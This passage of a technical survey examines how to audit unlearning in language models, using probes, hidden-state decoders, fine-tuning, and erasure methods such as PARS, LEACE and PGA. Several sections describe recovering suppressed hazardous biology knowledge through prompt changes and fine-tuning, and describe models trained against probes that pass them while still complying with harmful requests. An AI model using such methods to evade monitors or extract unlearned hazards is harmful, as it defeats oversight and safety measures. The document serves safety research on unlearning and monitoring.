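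Representation Rerouting and PB&J, two other unlearning methods, look as robust as RMU when only the prompt changes, but both lose most of their effect under tampering. TAR, a method meant to withstand fine-tuning, does not. But the TAR model could barely write, scoring 0.12 on a test of longer written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Its low biology score may therefore partly reflect general damage.

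Che and colleagues limited their fine-tuning to 16 steps and at most 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods they tested. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. A model's resistance to new prompts is therefore weak evidence that its weights no longer hold the knowledge.

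RMU does not resist every change of prompt. Łucki and colleagues brought this Zephyr-7B model to within 2.2 points of the original by breaking up the words that trigger the junk. Text placed in front of a question leaves those words intact. Rewriting the question could have removed some of them, but the answer options may still have contained others. Jang and colleagues' probes were therefore reading the same scrambled activations each time, so their repeated negative results add little to the first.

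### Biographies that a model can recite

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied models that had memorised facts and had never gone through unlearning. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A sixth fact, the city where the person worked, followed from the employer. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with the facts always in the same order and the full name only in the first sentence. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and ends with her employer, Meta Platforms, and its home city, Menlo Park.

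They trained a small language model, with 124 million weights, on only these biographies and went through the collection about 540 times. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested it on questions about the other half. Because they had invented all the data, they could be sure the model had never seen those questions.

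The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text up to a fact, it predicted the next token correctly more than 99% of the time. Five of the six facts are independent of one another, so the earlier sentences of a biography don't help predict them, and the information must have come from the weights. This information amounts to about 47 bits per person, or 4.7 million bits in total.

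After fine-tuning, the model correctly answered nearly all the questions about people in the training half, but only 9.7% of those about the other half. Most of those correct answers were birth dates, which it got right 33% of the time. The birth date directly follows the name in every biography. On the other five facts, the model averaged about 5%. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes through the biographies, did no better, and neither did many other fine-tuning settings.

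This is the same setup as Deeb and Roger's retraining on T, with questions about half of the people as T and questions about the other half as V. Here the retraining fails to bring out facts that are certainly in the weights, even with 50,000 people in T. An auditor who computed Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would at least notice the problem, because the original model would also do badly after the retraining.

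### Where in the text the facts become readable

To find out why the questions failed, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the model's last layer. In one set of tests, they ran the model on a biography and read the activations at the token just before each of the six facts. From each position, they tried to predict all the facts still to come. In another set, they gave the model only a person's full name and read the activations at the end-of-text marker.

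Probes for the employer scored about 1% after the birth date, 2% three facts into the biography, and 99.5% at the token just before the employer's name. Always guessing the most common employer would score 1.5%. An auditor who probed only the early positions would have concluded that the model did not know where these people worked.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the probes under favourable conditions. They trained the probes on 50,000 people and also allowed small adjustments to the model's input vectors, which an ordinary linear probe can't make. Allowing small changes inside the frozen model did not raise the scores significantly either.

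This happens because training rewards a language model for predicting the employer only at the point where the employer appears. By then the text has already given the name, the birth date, the city, the university and the field of study, always in the same order and the same words. The model can predict the employer from any combination of these, so it need not learn to do so from the name alone. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the resulting logic roughly as "born on this date and studied at this university, hence employed there". A question that gives only the name leaves out most of the details that the model uses to predict the employer.

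### Why varied wording helps

Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies while keeping the facts, the model and the rest of the training the same. The probe scores below are for the birth city, read just before the first fact in the biography. Guessing would score 2.5%. The question scores are averages over all six facts.

| Biographies in the training data | Probe for the birth city | Questions about other people |
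|---|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| One per person, shuffled order | 19.2% | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 44.6% | 41% |
| One wording in five different orders | 58.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in shuffled order | 100% | 96.6% |

When a person's employer comes last in one version of a biography and first in another, only the name always precedes it. The model then learns to retrieve the facts from the name, so a probe can find them and the model can use them to answer questions. Repeating the full name in every sentence has a similar effect. With five wordings that kept the facts in a fixed order, this repetition raised the probe's accuracy for the employer, again measured before the first fact, from 5.5% to 98.1%.

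The second row looks like an exception, since the probe did better there than in the first row and the questions went worse. But in shuffled biographies, the birth city is the very next fact one time in six, and the model is then about to write it. Suppose the probe is always right in those cases and guesses in the others. Its accuracy would be

$$\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{5}{6}\times 0.025 \approx 18.8\%,$$

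which is nearly all of the 19.2%. The model had not linked the city to the name at all. An average over positions that differ in this way can make it seem that a model weakly knows a fact everywhere, when it can retrieve the fact perfectly in a few places and nowhere else.

When the model received only a name, the probes' accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on the questions across all versions of the training data. For knowledge of this kind, a probe at the name predicts well whether the model can learn to answer questions, but it does not reliably show whether the weights contain the facts.

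Text about other people can affect whether the model links facts to a name. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people with five shuffled and reworded biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about this group. Accuracy on the original group, which still had one shuffled biography per person, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from books and Wikipedia instead did not have this effect. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training, instead of leaving them for later, also worked, with 86.6% accuracy on the other half.

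### Later work on memorised facts

Later studies support the main result but disagree about how far it extends. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reused the biographies and also treats varied wording as crucial for a model to gain usable knowledge. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that training a model further on a small set of documents was ineffective, and instead expanded the documents into a larger synthetic collection before training. However, *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) points out that studies of biographical facts conflict on how much paraphrasing helps. It also cites a model with 70 billion weights that recalled only 62.7% of the facts in its new training documents, even though the researchers had reworded them in sophisticated ways.

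The most direct challenge comes from *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an already pretrained model, to memorise invented facts written only as a name, a meaningless token and the answer. For "Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross", the training text contained only the two names with the token between them. After 20 passes, the model gave the right answer a high probability when prompted with the name and the token, but a probability near zero when prompted with the name alone.

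Then they fine-tuned it for one pass on half of the facts, now worded as an ordinary prompt. For the other half, the average probability of the right answer to the same prompt rose from 0.18 to 0.79. In another test with 100 facts about authors, fine-tuning on just one fact was enough for the model to answer about 76% of differently worded prompts. So facts memorised without any variation can become answerable after very little further training.

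The two results are probably compatible. In the bare facts, the answer always follows the name and one fixed token, so fine-tuning only has to teach the model that an ordinary question means the same as the token. When Wu and colleagues left out the token and had the model memorise only pairs of names, the model did not generalise. In the biographies, several sentences about other facts stand between the name and the employer, and a short question cannot replace them.

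Even after the fine-tuning, the probability of the right answer given the name alone stayed near zero. The model could now answer questions about facts it had memorised by rote, and a test at the bare name would still have missed them. (Wu and colleagues measured the model's predictions here, not a probe's.)

### Choosing prompts and token positions

In the ELM models, the link between a question and its answer existed, and training suppressed it. In the biography models trained on one version per person, the link from the name to most of the facts never formed. A probe that reads only the plain question in the ELM models, or only the name in the biography models, gives the same negative result. An auditor who also has the original model can distinguish the two cases. The original Zephyr-7B answers the plain questions, so ELM must have caused the drop. If someone applied unlearning to a biography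 model and then probed it at the name, the low score would not show whether the unlearning had any effect, because the score was already low. An auditor should therefore run each probe on the original model first and discard any combination of prompt and position where it finds nothing.

For facts that a model may have learned from a particular text, at least one of the prompts should be that text, word for word, up to the fact, and the probe should read the token just before the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that even a few words can matter, since a probe for the birth date could do better after a phrase such as "was born on" than directly after the name. However, earlier sentences in a real document may reveal the answer, as an employer's name reveals its home city. Running the same probe on a model that was not trained on the document would show how much of the score comes from the prompt.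 *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) tests small models trained on synthetic biographies both by having them complete a biography and by asking them questions, which would catch a fact that a model can produce in only one of the two tests.

Suppression is most likely to work on prompts that resemble the unlearning data, so an audit should also include prompts that differ from that data in language, length and spelling. The ELM results suggest trying plain irrelevant text as well as optimised attacks. In the comparison above, the best of five prompt attacks on an ELM model reached only 38%, while the Hindi text brought a model from the same collection to 54.7%.

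Testing more prompts also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 17 prompts and 32 layers, an auditor gets 544 probe scores. If those scores were independent, the highest would typically be about 30% by luck alone on the 636 held-out biology questions, so a best result of 30% is not evidence that the model still has the knowledge. To avoid this problem, the auditor can choose the prompt and layer using one part of the questions and report the score on another.

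## Hidden-state decoders: what a stronger reader finds that a linear probe misses

An auditor can also keep the prompt fixed and change the probe. The linear probes on the WMDP questions only chose among four options. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues replaced them with decoders that generate an answer from the activations at a given layer. The decoders produced supposedly unlearned material from nearly every model tested, including an RMU version of Zephyr-7B. It is hard to tell how much of this material came from the models and how much from the decoders' own training.

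### Training and scoring a decoder

The decoder is a logit lens with a trainable matrix. Reisizadeh and colleagues start from the unlearned model's own output step and train a separate copy of it for each layer, using questions and answers from the forget set. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\Big[-\sum_t \log P_{W_\ell}\big(a_t \mid h_\ell(q, a_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $W_\ell$ is the decoder's matrix and $h_\ell(q, a_{<t})$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ after the question $q$ and the part of the answer before token $t$. In the test, the decoder starts from the question alone and writes the answer token by token.

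At each step the decoder is still linear in the activations. It is more powerful than a linear probe because it reads a new activation for every token of the answer and has many more weights. On Zephyr-7B its matrix has $4{,}096 \times 32{,}000$ weights, or about 131 million, 8,000 times as many as a four-option linear probe.

The decoders trained on 80% of the forget-set items, for at most 50 passes, and the remaining 20% served as the test.

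| Benchmark | Model | Forget-set items | Held out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 400 questions about 20 invented authors | 80 | Share of answers that imply the correct one, as judged by another model |
| MUSE-News, text | LLaMA2-7B | 100 news articles | 20 | Overlap with the article's real continuation |
| MUSE-News, knowledge | LLaMA2-7B | 100 questions about the news | 20 | Share of the correct answer's words that appear |
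| WMDP, biology | Zephyr-7B | The usual questions, without the options | about 255 | Grade for hazardous content from a language model |

### What the decoders recovered

On TOFU, the decoders recovered more than the model's output revealed for almost every unlearning method. On MUSE-News, they reproduced a significant amount of article text from several layers, and in the last layers they scored higher than the output on the knowledge questions for all five methods tested. On the biology questions, the outputs of the GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO models scored near zero, yet the decoders still extracted substantial hazardous content from these models' activations.

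RMU's ranking changed the most. It had looked the most thorough on the four-option questions, scoring 31.2% compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, and linear probes had found almost nothing at any layer. But free-text decoders recovered substantially more knowledge after RMU than after the other methods.

One MUSE-News question shows the gap between activations and output. It asks what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, and the correct answer is 2005. The NPO model output 2004, but the decoder at layer 28, three layers before the last, produced 2005. The SimNPO model output 2000, and the output of SAM, a version of NPO designed to withstand relearning, began with 2001. The layer-28 decoders produced 2005 for both.

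The example isn't conclusive, because LLaMA2-7B could have worked out the year without the article it was supposed to forget. John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, and it was widely reported. The samples are also small. With 20 held-out items, the standard error of an average score can reach 11 percentage points.

Unlearning did not always lower the models' output scores much either. On the news questions, the five unlearned models still scored between 38.7 and 53.4 at the output, compared with 63.7 before unlearning. On TOFU, the original model scored only 26.7, and the three methods in the decoder test lowered this to between 15.6 and 18.6.

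### A direction that the output step ignores

Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove a theorem about how a model can hide information at its output. Suppose the final activation $h$ moves along some direction $v$ of length one. The token scores then change in proportion to $W_U v$. If all the entries of $W_U v$ are equal, every token's score rises or falls by the same amount, and the probabilities stay as they were, because the softmax function depends only on the differences between scores. The theorem measures how far $v$ is from this ideal by

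$$\varepsilon = \min_\lambda \max_i \big|(W_U v)_i - \lambda\big| .$$

Let $S$ be the sensitive content of the correct response, and write the final activation as

$$h = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi ,$$

where $r_0$ is the average activation, $\mu_S$ is the part along $v$ that depends on $S$, $\zeta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$, and $\xi$ is everything at right angles to $v$. If $Z$ is the next token and $C$ the text so far, then

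$$I(S;h) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\Big(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

$N(\mu_S)$ measures how spread out $\mu_S$ is, and equals its variance when $\mu_S$ is Gaussian. If that variance is 15 times the noise variance, the activation carries at least $\tfrac12\log_2 16 = 2$ bits about $S$, but the output carries none of them when $\varepsilon$ is zero.

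The first bound needs $\mu_S$ to vary continuously. For a fact with a fixed list of possible answers, such as a year, $N(\mu_S)$ is zero and the bound is trivial. The conclusion still holds there, as a small example shows. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and $W_U v = (5, 5, 5)$, and it adds $+v$ to its final activation if a fact is true and $-v$ if it is false. All three scores move up or down by 5, so the output is the same either way, but a linear probe that reads the component along $v$ always classifies the fact correctly.

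The theorem shows that this kind of hiding is possible, not that unlearning causes it. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found something close to it in classification networks. Many unlearning methods succeeded mainly by misaligning the last layer's features with the final classifier, and a new linear probe on those features recovered nearly the original accuracy. Language models can show a similar mismatch without any unlearning. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that, early in training, Pythia-6.9B's activations encoded whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output step could use this information.

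Such gaps seem to be uncommon in finished models. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared readings of the activations with the outputs of 12 models on three tests of general knowledge. The best method of scoring the output's answer letters beat the activation readings in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. The activation readings did better only on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and a reading that used the answer text without the question reached 96% of their accuracy there. So when a decoder clearly beats the output of an unlearned model, unlearning may well have caused the gap, but the auditor should first rule out cues in the text.

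The theorem describes the output step, which RMU does not change. RMU leaves $W_U$ alone, so exactly the same directions have no effect on the output as in the original model. In another model, decoding the answer at layer 28 does not prove that the output step is the cause, because layers 29 to 31 may have overwritten the answer. Testing the output step requires a decoder at the final layer.

The theorem covers only activations and outputs. The weights may still store $S$ when the activations carry no information about it, as in the two-weight network described at the start. Nor does finding information about $S$ in the activations show that the weights store it. In this theorem the weights are fixed and $S$ varies from one prompt to the next. Because each question has only one correct answer, any activation that identifies the question has full information about the answer in the technical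 sense, even in a model that never learned any of the answers.

### Could the decoder have learned the answers itself?

A decoder with 131 million weights might learn to answer the questions from its own training data, using the activations only to recognise each question. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to label words by part of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which each distinct word had a random label. The language model can't know these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them.

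A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the larger probe did almost as well on random labels, its high score on the real ones was much weaker evidence about the language model.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task a poor imitation of language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe made from a prompted language model scored 74.48% on random labels, although it had appeared the most selective in another comparison. The paper questions whether success on random labels is always due to the probe alone, since the activations may make some labels easier to learn than others.

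On TOFU, a decoder could do well by recognizing the author and reusing details from training. Each of the 20 authors has 20 questions, so a random split would put about 16 questions per author in the training set, and their answers may mention a birthplace or genre that comes up again in the other four. Random labels for individual questions would not help, because no question appears in both the training and test sets. A suitable control would swap whole sets of answers between authors and retrain the decoder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes this approach to a different problem. Its probes could have done well just by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came from, so one control gives all activations at the same position the same random label.

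An even better control is a model that was never trained on the forget set, like the one Song and colleagues used in their retraining test. For TOFU, models trained without the forgotten authors are publicly available. Reisizadeh and colleagues used neither such a model nor a control task. They compared the unlearned models with the original, which has all the knowledge in the forget set, so their results have an upper bound but no baseline for a model that lacks that knowledge.

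A probe can score high even on a model that has no knowledge to find. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish texts that a model had memorised from paraphrases that it had not. They then subtracted the accuracy that probes reach when distinguishing two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. The difference was 0.323 for Pythia-70M, averaged over its layers, but it was also 0.188 for a copy with random weights, which can't have memorised anything.

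The same problem is worse when the decoder is itself a language model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, taught a decoder invented facts about people, then gave it activations from a model that had never learned them. The decoder named the right attribute 37% of the time on average with one decoding method and 27% with another. When the model that produced the activations did know the facts, the averages were 35% and 24%. The decoder was evidently recognising the names and answering from its own weights, and sometimes guessing correctly, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

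This objection applies less to the decoders used on unlearned models, because a single output matrix holds far less knowledge than a whole language model. Those decoders probably did find some surviving information, given how easily fine-tuning undid the same unlearning methods, but nobody can say how much without a baseline.

### Do RMU's later layers compute the answer after all?

The RMU result seems to conflict with the earlier explanation of why linear probes failed on Zephyr-7B, which was that the edited layers scramble the activations, so the later layers never compute the answer. If a decoder can read the answer from the RMU model's activations, some layer must have computed it.

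However, the linear probes read activations from questions with their four options, while the decoders read activations from the questions alone. Individual words trigger RMU's junk vector, and leaving out the options removes some of those words. The later layers may therefore have computed more in the decoder test than in the multiple-choice test, just as they did when symbols broke up the trigger words.

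The scoring also differs, because an answer to a four-option question is marked right or wrong, while the judge gives partial credit for hazardous content. After training on about 1,000 answers from the same field, a decoder could write something relevant just by recognising the topic of the question. The ablation at layer 7 showed that RMU leaves enough information in the activations to do this.

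Comparing the decoder's accuracy across layers would help to separate these possibilities. The logit lens finds no correct answers in the original Zephyr-7B before layer 19, so a decoder that does as well at layer 5 as at later layers is probably reading the question from the hidden state and answering it itself. A sharp rise in accuracy around layer 19 in the RMU model, but not in a model that never learned the material, would be good evidence that the RMU model's later layers still compute answers. Scoring the decoder by which of the four options it assigns the highest probability would also make its result comparable with the linear probe's.

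Until someone runs such tests, the earlier explanation is best limited to what the linear probes measured. On the normally spelled multiple-choice questions, RMU's later layers mostly fail to compute which option is correct. They may still produce parts of the answer that a four-option probe isn't trained to detect. The conclusion about the weights rests on ablation and fine-tuning, so the decoder result doesn't change it.

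### PARS: unlearning against a decoder

Reisizadeh and colleagues then used the decoders to train a model. Their method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), adds a third term to an ordinary unlearning loss:

$$\min_\theta \Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)\Big].$$

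Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L_p$ is a set of layers, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ are the decoders that best predict forget-set text from the activations at those layers. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$ is their total prediction loss. It has a minus sign, so the training objective improves when even the best decoders predict poorly. The forget loss is the one used in NPO. On MUSE-News the decoders read layers 24, 26, 28 and 30, and they added about two hours to the training time.

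To test whether the unlearning would last, the researchers fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. The scores below are from the outputs on MUSE-News.

| Method | Article text, before | Article text, after | Knowledge, before | Knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
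| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 49.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS had the lowest scores after relearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues state that it reduced the text score by 61% and the knowledge score by 19% relative to SAM, but their table shows reductions of 35% for the text score (from 41.3 to 26.8) and 10% for the knowledge score (from 50.1 to 45.3).

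Some of the rise during relearning must come from fine-tuning teaching the models the text directly, because the GradDiff and SimNPO models ended up reproducing the articles better than the original model had. PARS may have made the old text harder to recover, or it may have made the model slower to learn these articles again. Deeb and Roger's retraining test would better distinguish these two possibilities.

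The advantage is smaller on TOFU. PARS lowered the output score from 26.7 to 13.0, the best result of any method, but relearning raised it to 20.4, the same as for plain NPO. Relearning raised the RMU model's score from 17.4 to 26.4, almost the original score. According to the paper's introduction, PARS achieves perfect forgetting on TOFU and reduces leakage by 82.7% when the model answers each question 64 times. In the results table, however, that leakage falls only from 84.3% to 73.7%, so the PARS model still answered nearly three quarters of the questions correctly at least once.

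Another result suggests that PARS overshoots. On a membership test, which judges from a model's token probabilities whether a text was in its training data, the original model scored −1.8, the other methods between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. The researchers count a lower score as better forgetting. But the score is in standard deviations, and a model that had never read the texts would be very unlikely to give their words such low probabilities. Anyone who ran this test on the PARS model could probably pick out the texts it was trained to forget.

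### When the probe becomes the training target

After this kind of training, a low decoder score is much weaker evidence of removal. Suppose a decoder finds nothing in 90% of models that have lost some knowledge and in 10% of those that still have it. A negative result is then nine times as likely if the knowledge is gone. Now suppose developers train all the models to make the decoder fail, and it finds nothing in 95% of the models without the knowledge and 90% of those with it. A negative result is now only slightly more likely if the knowledge is gone, because the training usually produces one either way. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

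The problem is older than language-model unlearning. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers against an adversary trained to predict the writer's demographic group from the classifiers' activations. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same activations still did substantially better than chance.

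PARS keeps refitting its decoders, which makes evasion harder than with a fixed probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared the two approaches on models that complied with harmful requests. With a fixed probe, the models soon passed the probe completely but kept complying. With continuously updated probes, harmful compliance fell, and in a separate experiment a model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75. Training against a probe can therefore change a model's behavior as well as its activations.

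But new linear probes could still distinguish harmful text from harmless text about as well as before the training. They scored 0.85 to 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. This helps anyone who wants to keep monitoring a model, but it would be a failure in unlearning, where the aim is that no new probe can find the information.

Rupa and Andy show how misleading the targeted probe's score can become. They trained Pythia-70M so that memorised texts and paraphrases would look alike along the direction that a linear probe reads. A new probe at the last layer then had an accuracy of 0%, which an auditor might take for complete erasure. But it had put every text in the wrong class, so reversing its answers gave 100%. (The test may contribute to this. If training makes the differences between memorised texts and paraphrases cancel out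 on average, the pairs used to fit the probe point the opposite way from the pair left out.)

Their training targeted activations at the last token of each text. Probes that averaged over all tokens still reached 91% to 96% in the middle layers. When the researchers extended the training to these averages, a linear probe fell to 55% at one middle layer, but the best non-linear classifier there still reached 79%. Methods that erase only what a linear probe can read can also leave information that a non-linear classifier can recover.

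An auditor of a PARS model should therefore use readers that its training did not target. In the stag-party example, the decoder on the PARS model wrote "2 Silicon Valley techies" instead of a year, but it was reading layer 28, one of the four layers PARS had trained against. Decoders at other layers, or classifiers of a different type, would be more informative. Tests that change the weights are even more independent of the training, because PARS penalises only what its decoders can read with the weights unchanged.

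## Linear erasure: removing only what a linear probe can read

PARS trains a model until certain decoders fail, whereas linear erasure methods edit the activations directly. The best of these methods guarantees that no linear probe trained on the edited activations can do better than a constant guess. Researchers developed them mainly to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender and to learn what information a network relies on. They also show auditors that a small change to the activations can be enough to leave a linear probe with nothing to find.

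### An early warning from word embeddings

A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector points along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". To remove the bias, they took every word that should be gender-neutral and deleted its vector's component along a gender direction.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that most of the bias could still be recovered. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 of the edited vectors and tested on the other 4,000 identified the original bias 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before the edit. Clustering, which uses no labels, sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two groups that matched their gender 92.5% of the time. "Nurse" was no longer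 closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver" because the edit had hardly changed the distances between words.

This is an old result about a much simpler kind of model. It left open whether a linear classifier could also have recovered the bias, because the edit had removed only one direction.

### Nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) answered this in *Null It Out* with a method called iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then delete the direction of its weights from every vector, using the same operation as the directional ablation that brought back RMU's suppressed answers. They repeat this with a new classifier trained on what is left, until no linear classifier beats guessing. Each step projects the vectors into the last classifier's nullspace,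 where its output is always zero.

A linear classifier originally distinguished the embeddings of male-biased and female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of linear erasure, it scored 49.3%. A neural network with one small hidden layer still scored 85.0% on the same edited vectors, so most of the information had survived in a form that linear classifiers can't use.

The number of rounds depends on which directions the method deletes. Suppose two classes differ by 1 on average in each of two numbers, and the second number is much noisier. A classifier will rely almost entirely on the first number. Deleting it leaves the difference in the second, so the method needs another round. Deleting the direction that connects the two class averages removes both differences at once. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection based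 on the class averages protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and disturbed the other relations between words less.

### LEACE and the condition of equal means

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

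The proof that equal means are enough takes one line. Probes are trained with a convex loss, and for such a loss the average over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average. With $Y$ for the class and $\bar h$ for the overall mean,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(Wh+b,\,Y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(W\,\mathbb{E}[h\mid Y]+b,\,Y\big)\;=\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(W\bar h+b,\,Y\big).$$

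The probe therefore does no better than if someone had replaced every activation with the mean of its class. When those means are equal, the replacement gives the probe the same vector every time, so the probe does no better than one that always gives the same answer. Conversely, if the means differ at all, some linear probe has a lower loss than any constant guess, under the loss that researchers normally use to train probes.

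LEACE makes the means equal with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by average squared distance. For two classes whose means differ by $\delta$, and activations with an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, its formula reduces to

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\bar h)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta .$$

If the classes are equally common, the fraction averages $+\tfrac12$ in one class and $-\tfrac12$ in the other, so the edit moves both means to their midpoint.

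As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, this erasure removes at most one direction for a two-way property. With four classes, it removes at most three. Changing Zephyr-7B's activations along three of 4,096 directions could therefore make any linear probe for the correct answer to the WMDP questions useless, at least on the questions used to compute the means. The model's weights would not have to change.

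### Four points that defeat a linear probe

Activations can still hold a lot of information about a class when the class means are equal, as the earlier example of bridges shows. In that example, two numbers had the same sign for one class and opposite signs for the other. This pattern is known as XOR, and it has four equally common points.

| First number | Second number | Product | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
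| +1 | +1 | +1 | before 1900 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | before 1900 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | after 1900 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | after 1900 |

Both classes have mean $(0,0)$, so a trained linear probe scores only 50%. LEACE would leave these points unchanged, because there is no difference between the means to remove. Yet the two numbers together determine the class, which is one bit of information per bridge, and a nonlinear probe that multiplies them scores 100%.

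The guarantee covers the loss that a probe minimises in training, but not its accuracy. A linear rule that answers "before 1900" only when the two numbers sum to more than 1 gets three of the four points right. Ordinary training would not find this rule, because its loss is no lower than that of a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a related point about ranking. Suppose three out of four items in one class score +1 and the fourth scores −3, while all items in the other class score 0. Both classes average zero, but an item from the first class outranks one from the second 75% of the time.

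Classes can also have equal means over a whole dataset but different means within part of it. Among the bridges whose first number is +1, the second number alone determines the answer, and a linear probe trained only on those bridges scores 100%. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a classifier might likewise recover gender among nurses even when it fails on all professions together. An auditor who finds nothing in a mixed set of biology questions should therefore probe the larger topics separately.

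A model can also turn the hidden information back into a linear form. An MLP needs only two neurons for the XOR points, one that responds when both numbers are positive and one that responds when both are negative. If the MLP adds the sum of their outputs to the residual stream, a linear probe scores 50% before that layer and 100% after it. To remove a property from a whole network, Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing.

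### A probe for memorised text

Rupa and Andy adapted linear erasure to unlearning. Their method, Probe-Geometry Alignment (PGA), is the training described earlier, which makes memorised texts and paraphrases look alike to a linear probe. The memorised texts include software licences, and each has a paraphrase in the same style that the model can't recite. The paraphrase of the MIT licence, for instance, begins "Permission is explicitly denied" instead of "Permission is hereby granted". The researchers train the probe on all pairs but one, test it on the pair left out, and repeat this for every pair. The probe can score well only by using something that memorised texts have in common.

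This property has little to do with the model's ability to recite the texts. Deleting the probe's direction from the activations at layer 4 of Pythia-70M reduced the probe's advantage over its control from 0.643 to 0.161 at that layer. The log-probability of the memorised texts fell by at most 0.116 per token, so each correct token became at most about 11% less likely on average.

The probe can also fail without any erasure. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it memorised an invented secret, then applied a probe trained on the naturally memorised texts. The probe scored 50% on the secret at six of seven depths and 52.1% at the other.

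Instead of deleting directions while the model runs, PGA changes the weights. It trains the model to minimise

$$\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \frac{\lambda}{N\,|A|}\sum_{\ell\in A}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\hat w_\ell\cdot\big(h_{\ell,i}^{\text{memorised}}-h_{\ell,i}^{\text{paraphrase}}\big)\Big)^2 .$$

The first term is the prediction loss on harmless text, with weight $\lambda_c$. In the second, $N$ is the number of pairs, $A$ is a set of layers, and $\hat w_\ell$ is the direction of the current probe at layer $\ell$. The penalty trains the model to have similar activations for the two texts in each pair, but only along that direction. Because the direction changes during training, the researchers refit the probe regularly, every 25 steps on Pythia-70M. If the penalty reaches zero, the class means are equal along $\hat w_\ell$, but a new probe can use another direction.

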